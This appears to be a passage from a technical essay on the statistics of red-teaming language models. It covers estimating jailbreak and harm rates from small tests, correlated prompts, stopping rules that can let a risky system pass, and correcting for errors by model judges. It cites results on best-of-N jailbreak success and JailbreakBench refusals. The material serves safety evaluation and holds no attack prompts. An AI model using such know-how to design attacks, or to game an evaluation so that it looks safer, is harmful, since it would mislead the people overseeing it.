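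These figures assume that attacks rarely work even on the riskier system, but a skilled attacker can do better. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of risky systems and 10% of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the system is risky by 9. If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, with the rate for risky systems unchanged, even five unsuccessful campaigns divide those odds by only 7.6. Kaur made up these rates to illustrate the formula. To measure the success rate on risky systems, a tester has to run the attack on a model known to have the dangerous behaviour, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory publishes such a result.

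Even the simplest interval requires the number of failures and the number of trials. A published "0%" might be 0 in 30, with an exact upper limit of 9.5%, or 2 in 500 after rounding. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers use different units in their denominators. In one selected result from OpenAI, the denominator is the number of repeated runs of a single task, while in one from Anthropic it is the number of tasks, each attempted thirty times.

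In nine public disclosures from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the published counts don't show what share of those responses were harmful.

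## Repeated prompts, stopping rules and judge errors

The formulas so far assume that trials are independent, that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance, and that the judge labelled every trial correctly. The first assumption fails for Anthropic's Claude 2 test, which has five responses to each prompt. Responses to the same prompt tend to have the same outcome, so the 1,640 responses amount to fewer than 1,640 independent trials.

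### Thirty trials from six prompts

Suppose a tester writes six prompts and runs each of them five times. Take an outcome with true rate p, and let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. One run has variance p(1 − p), and two runs of the same prompt have covariance ρp(1 − p). The count from m runs of one prompt therefore has variance

m·p(1 − p) + m(m − 1)·ρ·p(1 − p) = m·p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

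Different prompts are independent, so their variances add, and the raw frequency over all n trials has variance

[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Statisticians call the second bracket the design effect, D. With five runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, D is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The raw frequency then has variance p(1 − p)/10, the same as it would have from ten independent trials.

Repetition leaves the average of both estimates unchanged, so the raw frequency is still unbiased and the posterior mean keeps the same bias. Only the variances triple. If the correlation is the same for every outcome category, the posterior mean's total squared error is

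[n·D·(1 − Σp²) + s²Σ(t − p)²] / (n + s)².

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives a best prior strength of D(1 − Σp²)/Σ(t − p)², D times the earlier value. On the mostly safe system, the best strength rises from 0.30 to 0.91, close to the Perks prior's strength of 1. The Perks prior's error is (30 × 3 × 0.18635 + 0.61365)/31² = 0.0181, and the raw frequencies' error is 3 × 0.18635/30 = 0.0186. The ratio of the Perks error to the raw-frequency error is 0.97, compared with 1.04 for independent trials.

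The table shows other ways to get thirty trials on the mostly safe system, all with a correlation of 0.5.

| Prompts × runs | Equivalent independent trials | Best prior strength | Perks error relative to raw | Uniform error relative to raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 1 | 30 | 0.30 | 1.04 | 2.75 |
| 15 × 2 | 20 | 0.46 | 1.01 | 2.08 |
| 6 × 5 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| 3 × 10 | 5.5 | 1.67 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
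| 1 × 30 | 1.9 | 4.71 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The priors look better further down the table only because the raw frequencies get worse. No prior makes up for testing too few prompts. With six prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent number of independent trials never exceeds 6/0.5 = 12, however many times the tester runs each prompt. Running thirty different prompts once each would take the same number of runs and be equivalent to thirty independent trials.

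The loss occurs only if the rate describes a wider population of prompts. If the tester wants the average rate for these six prompts alone, repeating each prompt the same number of times is efficient. The raw frequency's squared error is then, on average, half what the independent-trials formula gives.

### Estimating and allowing for the correlation

The results contain some evidence about the correlation. Suppose the six prompts in the running example had 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4 failures. The sample variance of their failure frequencies is 0.096. If all runs were independent with a failure rate of 20%, the expected variance would be 0.2 × 0.8/5 = 0.032. The ratio of the two, 3, estimates the design effect.

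A simple correction is to divide all the counts by the design effect, D, before adding the prior. The posterior mean becomes (x/D + s·t)/(n/D + s), which equals the ordinary posterior mean with a prior D times as strong. The correction also widens the credible interval. Under a uniform prior on two categories, six failures in thirty independent trials give an interval of 9.6% to 37.5% for the total failure rate. If the design effect is three, the same counts become two failures in ten, and the interval runs from 6.0% to 51.8%. Without the correction, intervals contain the true rate too rarely, as Bowyer and colleagues found for simple intervals in their clustered experiment.

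Six prompts give only a rough estimate of the design effect, though. If the same six failures had been split across the prompts as 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2, the estimate would be exactly 1, indicating no correlation. If no run fails, the tester can't estimate the correlation from the data and has to assume a value. The 95% upper limit under the two-category uniform prior is then 9.2% if the runs are independent and 34.8% if runs of the same prompt always agree, since the test then amounts to six trials. A team that publishes "0 failures in 30" should therefore also publish the number of different prompts.

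### A separate rate for each prompt

Another approach is to model each prompt's rate directly. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* gives every prompt its own beta prior and updates it with that prompt's runs. The posteriors can be used to calculate the average rate over all prompts, the rate for the worst prompt, or the number of prompts whose rate exceeds a threshold.

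On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, GPT-4o mini refused most requests more than 95% of the time, but the posterior probability that it refused at least one of the 100 less than 2% of the time was 90%. An average refusal rate would not reveal that request, and running each prompt once would show only that the model had failed to refuse it once.

The per-prompt posteriors can also guide which prompt to run next. After each run, the "greedy" version of the method picks the prompt whose next result should most reduce the variance of the number of prompts above the threshold. The comparison method ran the prompts in rotation. The table shows how many fewer runs the greedy version needed to reach the accuracy that rotation achieved with its full budget.

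| Benchmark | Prompts | What counts as a pass | Threshold | Runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 27 | An agent answers a question using web search | 90% | 40% |
| ALFWorld | 15 | An agent completes a simulated household task | 90% | 47% |
| MT-Bench | 80 | A judge prefers one model's answer to another's | 75% | 48% |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | The model refuses a harmful request | 95% | None |

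JailbreakBench showed no gain when the test was whether a prompt's refusal rate was above 95%, because almost all the prompts needed many runs to confirm this and there was little to prioritise. At thresholds of 80% or below, a few refusals were enough to decide most prompts, and the method saved 54% to 84% of the runs by concentrating on the uncertain prompts.

These savings apply to counting prompts above a threshold and may not carry over to estimating the average failure rate. They also reflect how quickly the estimate approaches the posterior from all the stored runs. Measured against that posterior, the greedy method's error after ten runs per prompt was about a third of rotation's on the two agent benchmarks. When the reference was instead the number of prompts whose raw frequency exceeded the threshold, the greedy method's advantage fell to 11% on GAIA and 2% on ALFWorld. That count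 is itself noisy because each prompt has only twenty stored runs.

Choosing prompts in this way distorts the pooled counts. Suppose five prompts never succeed and a sixth succeeds half the time, so the average rate is 8.3%. If the sixth prompt gets fifteen runs and the others get three each, the pooled raw frequency averages 7.5/30 = 25%. A single Dirichlet prior on the pooled counts does not help. The tester has to estimate each prompt's rate separately and average the six estimates with equal weight.

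### How separate priors add up

Separate priors have a cost of their own, because their strengths add up. If each of M prompts has a prior of strength s and the same number of runs, the average of the posterior means is

(x + M·s·t)/(n + M·s).

In the running example, giving each of the six prompts its own uniform prior on five categories adds thirty imaginary trials in total. The estimated refusal rate falls to (24 + 6)/(30 + 30) = 50%, compared with 71% under one uniform prior for all six prompts and 80% in the raw data.

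The threshold count is just as sensitive to the prior. If a model has refused a prompt five times out of five, the probability that the prompt's refusal rate is above 95% is 26% under a uniform prior on two outcomes and 89% under a prior worth a tenth of a trial for each outcome. In the paper's own check on JailbreakBench, with an average of five runs per prompt, switching between such priors changed the average error of the estimated count by 60 to 70 prompts out of 100.

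Learning the distribution of prompt rates from all the prompts together avoids this problem, just as a shared prior does for attack categories. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply this idea to attackers who can try many times. Their method, SABER, assumes that the success rates of different harmful queries follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and it estimates both by maximum likelihood from a modest number of attempts per query. The share of queries on which N attempts all fail is then approximately

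[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many queries have rates close to zero, so the share falls slowly as attempts increase.

The spread of success rates across queries strongly affects how many queries have at least one success after repeated attempts. If every query had a success rate of 10%, almost all would have at least one success in a hundred attempts. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the average rate is still 10%, but only 41% of queries would.

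Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 queries with twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. They used 100 attempts per query to predict the share of queries that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Using each query's raw frequency instead gave an average error of 12.0 points, because a raw frequency of zero after 100 attempts implies that the query will never succeed. They also found that one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

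Under a beta distribution, two attempts on the same query have a correlation of 1/(α + β + 1). Feng and colleagues report that α is often below 1 and β below 2 in their fits, which puts the correlation above 0.25. Five attempts on one query are then worth fewer than 2.5 independent ones. These values are specific to the queries, attack, model and judge used, so a tester would need to check them before applying them to another test.

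### Stopping at the first failure

Testers do not always decide in advance how many trials to run. Suppose a tester stops as soon as an attack works, and the true failure rate p is 5%. If the first failure comes on trial N, the raw frequency is 1/N, which averages

p·ln(1/p)/(1 − p) = 0.05 × 2.996/0.95 = 15.8%.

The posterior mean under a uniform prior on two outcomes is 2/(N + 2). With q = 1 − p, it averages

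(2p/q³) × [ln(1/p) − q − q²/2] = 18.6%.

Both are more than three times the true rate. Early failures produce short tests with very high estimates, and each short test counts as much in the average as a long one. One test in twenty fails on its first trial and has a raw frequency of 100%.

The posterior mean has a larger bias than the raw frequency but a smaller squared error, 0.046 against 0.063, because it never exceeds 2/3. Both errors are large compared with the 0.0024 that the raw frequency would have in a fixed test of twenty trials, the average length of these tests.

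If a tester stops at the first failure, the only unbiased estimate of the failure rate is 100% when the first trial fails and 0% otherwise, so no sensible estimate is unbiased. A tester who instead continues to the rth failure, with r at least 2, can use (r − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the total number of trials. This estimate is unbiased and behaves reasonably once r is more than two or three, though fixing the number of trials in advance is simpler.

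### What remains valid about the posterior

A Bayesian can nevertheless use the usual posterior without adjusting for the stopping rule. A test with N − 1 safe trials followed by a failure has probability p(1 − p)^(N − 1), whether the tester stopped because of the failure or had planned N trials. The decision to stop depends on results already in the data, so it adds no factor that involves p, and the same prior and results give the same posterior. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) relies on this result, the Stopping Rule Principle, to justify ending evaluations early.

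The guarantee applies to systems drawn from the prior, not to repeated tests of one system. If failure rates really were uniform between 0 and 1, the systems whose first failure came on trial 14 would have an average true rate of 2/16, or 12.5%, which equals the posterior mean. For a single system tested repeatedly under the stopping rule above, the posterior mean is too high on average when the true rate is 5%, and too low when the true rate is 90%, where it averages 65%. These errors cancel out when averaged over the uniform prior, but a red-teamer who mostly tests safe systems will mostly see the overestimates.

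The opposite stopping rule can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a developer keeps testing until the posterior probability that the failure rate is below 10% reaches 95%, using a uniform prior on two outcomes. A system passes after 28 trials with no failures, 45 with one, or 60 with two. A system that fails in exactly 10% of trials has a 5.2% chance of passing by trial 28, about the 5% risk that the 95% threshold suggests. That chance rises to 7.9% by trial 45 and 9.8% by trial 60, and keeps rising with further testing. Each posterior is still correct given the prior, but the developer has had several chances to pass. An outside reader therefore needs to know the stopping rule, and can simulate it at a few true failure rates to see how often a bad system would pass.

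### Stopping when the interval is narrow

Pilditch, of the UK's AI Security Institute, built a package called optstop that stops a test when its credible interval (97% by default) is narrower than a chosen width. Stopping at a chosen width is safer than stopping at a failure or a pass, because the target is precision instead of a particular result. But the width also depends on the results, and a run of refusals narrows it quickly.

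Pilditch tested the package in nine settings, combining three types of score with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 test items with ten runs per item, and the rule ended testing once the interval was less than five percentage points wide. This would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the planned trials. The scores at the stopping point differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. These differences measure the effect of stopping early, not how far either score was from the true rate. In a separate simulation of the model for yes/no results, nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time.

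This rule does not help a thirty-trial test. With no failures and a uniform prior on two outcomes, the shortest 97% interval runs from 0 to 10.7%, so the rule would require more trials. Narrowing the interval to less than five percentage points would take 68 trials without a failure.

When the estimated score is below 1%, the package multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, because rare events may not have happened yet. In the simple example above, this raises the requirement from 68 clean trials to 348. For this safeguard to work, red-teamers have to score successful attacks as 1. If they score refusals as 1 instead, a safe system will get a high score and the adjustment won't apply. None of the nine settings had a score low enough to trigger the adjustment, though Pilditch tested it separately.

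The Stopping Rule Principle also requires a prior that does not depend on the data. The package's model for a whole group of items meets this condition, but its model for a single yes/no item does not, because it centres the prior on the results so far. Pilditch acknowledges this but argues that the prior has almost no influence by the time testing of an item stops.

For scores with several ordered levels, optstop normally uses a model that respects the order, but it can fall back on a hierarchical Dirichlet model. The fallback puts a uniform Dirichlet prior on the average category rates. Each item's rates come from a Dirichlet distribution around that average, and the strength of this distribution, κ, has a gamma prior with mean 20. Two runs of the same item have a correlation of 1/(κ + 1), so this prior gives only a 4% probability to correlations above 0.25. The fits by Feng and colleagues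 suggest that such correlations are common in jailbreak tests. A red-teamer who uses this model with few prompts should choose a prior that gives more weight to small values of κ.

The rule for ordered scores also serves a different purpose from most red-teaming. It ends testing when the most common category is clear and the outcomes are concentrated enough, or when their spread has been measured. On the mostly safe system, refusal soon becomes the clear most common outcome. Testing could then end long before there was enough data to tell whether data leaks happen in 1.5% of trials or 0.1%. For rare outcomes, the rule is better based on the upper limit on the rate of each outcome that matters.

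### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Suppose a system's true failure rate is 4%. A model judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the safe trials. On average it reports

0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 8.4%.

More than half of the flagged trials are safe, because safe trials are much more common than failures. According to a formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), this judge flags too many trials when the true failure rate is below 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10), or one third, and too few when it is above.

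Neither estimate allows for this. As the number of trials grows, the raw frequency and the posterior mean both approach 8.4%. With thirty trials, the posterior mean under a uniform prior on two outcomes averages (2.52 + 1)/32 = 11%. Because the prior describes the system's outcome rates and not the errors in the labels, one with a low enough mean could bring the estimate down to 4% in a small test only by luck, and its effect would fade in a larger test.

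### Correcting the reported rate

If the judge's error rates are known, one can work backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction, due to Rogan and Gladen (1978), by solving the equation above for the true rate:

corrected rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate)/(catch rate − false-alarm rate).

Here it gives (0.084 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 4%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and failing trials equally often.

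Dividing by J also increases random error, multiplying the variance by 1/J². In practice the tester must estimate the judge's error rates from trials that a person has also labelled, which adds variance. The next table gives typical errors (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points, using the large-sample variance formula from Lee and colleagues. The last column assumes that a person has labelled fifty safe and fifty failing trials.

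| Trials | Perfect judge | Uncorrected | Corrected, judge's error rates known | Corrected, error rates estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| 300 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 3.5 |

With thirty trials and a hundred human labels, the correction removes the bias but leaves the total error slightly higher than it would be without the correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites the same finding from epidemiology, where researchers use this correction for imperfect diagnostic tests. With more trials, the correction is clearly worthwhile, but the error then depends mainly on the number of human labels.

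The corrected rate can also be negative. If the judge flags one trial in thirty, the formula gives (0.033 − 0.05)/0.85 = −2.0%, and if it flags none, the formula gives −5.9%. For this system and judge, 27% of thirty-trial tests give a negative estimate. Replacing negative values with zero makes the result reportable, but it brings back the zero estimates that people use priors to avoid.

Testers can skip the division when they test a system against a fixed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit into the rate that the judge would report for a system exactly at the limit. For a limit of 5%, that is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 9.25%, and the tester compares the judge's raw rate with this figure. The converted limit is uncertain because the judge's error rates are estimates.

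With more than two outcomes, the error rates form a table called a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each true outcome. Multiplying this matrix by the true rates gives the reported rates, and multiplying its inverse by the reported rates gives the corrected rates. A matrix for five categories contains twenty separate error rates. Rare outcomes are the hardest to calibrate. If 1.5% of trials are data leaks, a person would have to label about 1,300 randomly chosen trials to find twenty leaks.

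### Which trials to label

A tester can get around that shortage by deliberately choosing more trials with failures to label, but not every correction works with such a sample. A popular alternative, prediction-powered inference, measures the average difference between human and judge labels and adds it to the reported rate. This works if the labelled trials are a random sample. But if half of them are failures, a person records a 50% failure rate and the judge records 47.5%. Adding the 2.5-point difference to the reported 8.4% gives 10.9%, which is further from the true 4% than the uncorrected rate. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid here, because it needs only the judge's error rates to be the same in the labelled set and the test.

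That assumption can also fail. Fiedler examined judges that graded two models' answers to the same biology questions. One judge had a Youden's J of 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Using the same error rates for both models can produce a confident conclusion that the worse model is better. In simulations where J differed by 0.3 between the models, this shared correction had more bias and worse coverage than the uncorrected comparison. Prediction-powered inference was more stable there because it used labelled answers from the model under test. A red team runs the same risk if it calibrates its judge on an old version of a system and reuses the result for a new one, particularly if the new version refuses in a different style.

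Lee and colleagues also compare two uses of human labels: calibrating the judge and estimating the failure rate directly. With the judge in this example and a true failure rate of 4%, direct estimation is more precise. If a person labels m random trials, the raw frequency has variance 0.038/m. If the same labels are used to calibrate the judge, which then scores unlimited trials, the variance is about 0.068/m. None of the seven judges they examined on a set of human preferences was accurate enough to make calibration the better use, although some judges were on easier tasks. For a test of thirty trials, the best way to deal with judge errors is usually for a person to read all thirty transcripts.

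### Priors on the judge's error rates

When that is too expensive, a Bayesian model can treat the judge's error rates as unknowns too. Each true outcome gets a Dirichlet prior over the labels that the judge might give it, and human-labelled trials update these priors by adding to the counts. The system's outcome rates have their own Dirichlet prior. To combine everything, a sampler repeats the following steps thousands of times:

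1. Draw a possible true outcome for each trial that only the judge has labelled, with probability proportional to the outcome's current rate times the chance that the judge would give that label.
2. Add up these outcomes, together with the human labels.
3. Draw new outcome rates and new error rates from the Dirichlet posteriors for those counts.

The draws give estimates and credible intervals that include the uncertainty about the judge, and no estimate can be negative. If the person used the trials' outcomes to choose which ones to label, those labels should update only the judge's error rates.

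The simplest version has two outcomes and a judge whose error rates are known. With a uniform prior on the true failure rate, it gives:

| Flagged in 30 trials | Raw frequency | Rogan–Gladen correction | Bayesian correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −5.9% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 3.3% | −2.0% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 17.6% | 19.9% |

Each Bayesian estimate is plausible on its own, but the estimates are still too high on average. For a system with a true failure rate of 4%, they average 8.8%, slightly more than the uncorrected raw frequency. The model accounts for judge errors correctly, but the uniform prior has a mean failure rate of 50%, and thirty noisy labels are too few to outweigh it. A prior mean based on earlier tests would help more here than with a perfect judge, because noisy labels carry less information.

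Default priors on the judge's error rates can also cause problems. Suppose a person has confirmed forty refusals, of which the judge labelled 38 as refusals and two as partial compliance. With a uniform prior over five labels, the estimated probability that the judge labels a refusal as a data leak is 1/45, even though it made no such error in the forty cases. In a test of thirty trials with 27 refusals, this gives 0.6 expected false reports of a leak, more than the 0.45 real leaks expected at a true rate of 1.5%. Under this model, a single reported leak is therefore more likely to be a judge error than a real leak. A weaker prior, or one that makes such confusions unlikely, avoids this.

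*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses part of the Bayesian approach. Shen and colleagues compute 75% credible intervals for the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate from a small human-labelled set, using uniform priors. They then find the failure rate and judge rates that make all the labels most probable, keeping the judge's rates within those intervals. These limits introduce some bias but reduce the variance. They report up to about 9% lower squared error than comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when they fitted the model separately for different levels of the judge's confidence. The improvement was largest when human labels were scarce.

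### Asking the judge again

Running the same judge several times on each transcript repeats many of the same mistakes. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open models, with ten judgments per item. They drew 150 of their 250 items from a benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On those 150, the correlation between judgments of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the design-effect formula, ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

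Ignoring this correlation also makes estimates of the judge's error rates unreliable when there are no human labels to fit them to. Zhang and Martinez fitted a model that infers the true labels from repeated judgments. When they assumed the judgments were independent, the model's 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings. Adding one parameter for the correlation raised coverage to 90% on the balanced data. Even with this parameter, the model works only if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and it works poorly when the difference is small.

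Most of these corrections treat human labels as correct, but those labels contain errors too. *BayesJudge* (2026) gives each human rater a confusion matrix, with Dirichlet counts for each row that grow as labels come in. In red-teaming, people may well disagree about where partial compliance begins, so a correction based on one person's labels estimates the failure rate by that person's standard.
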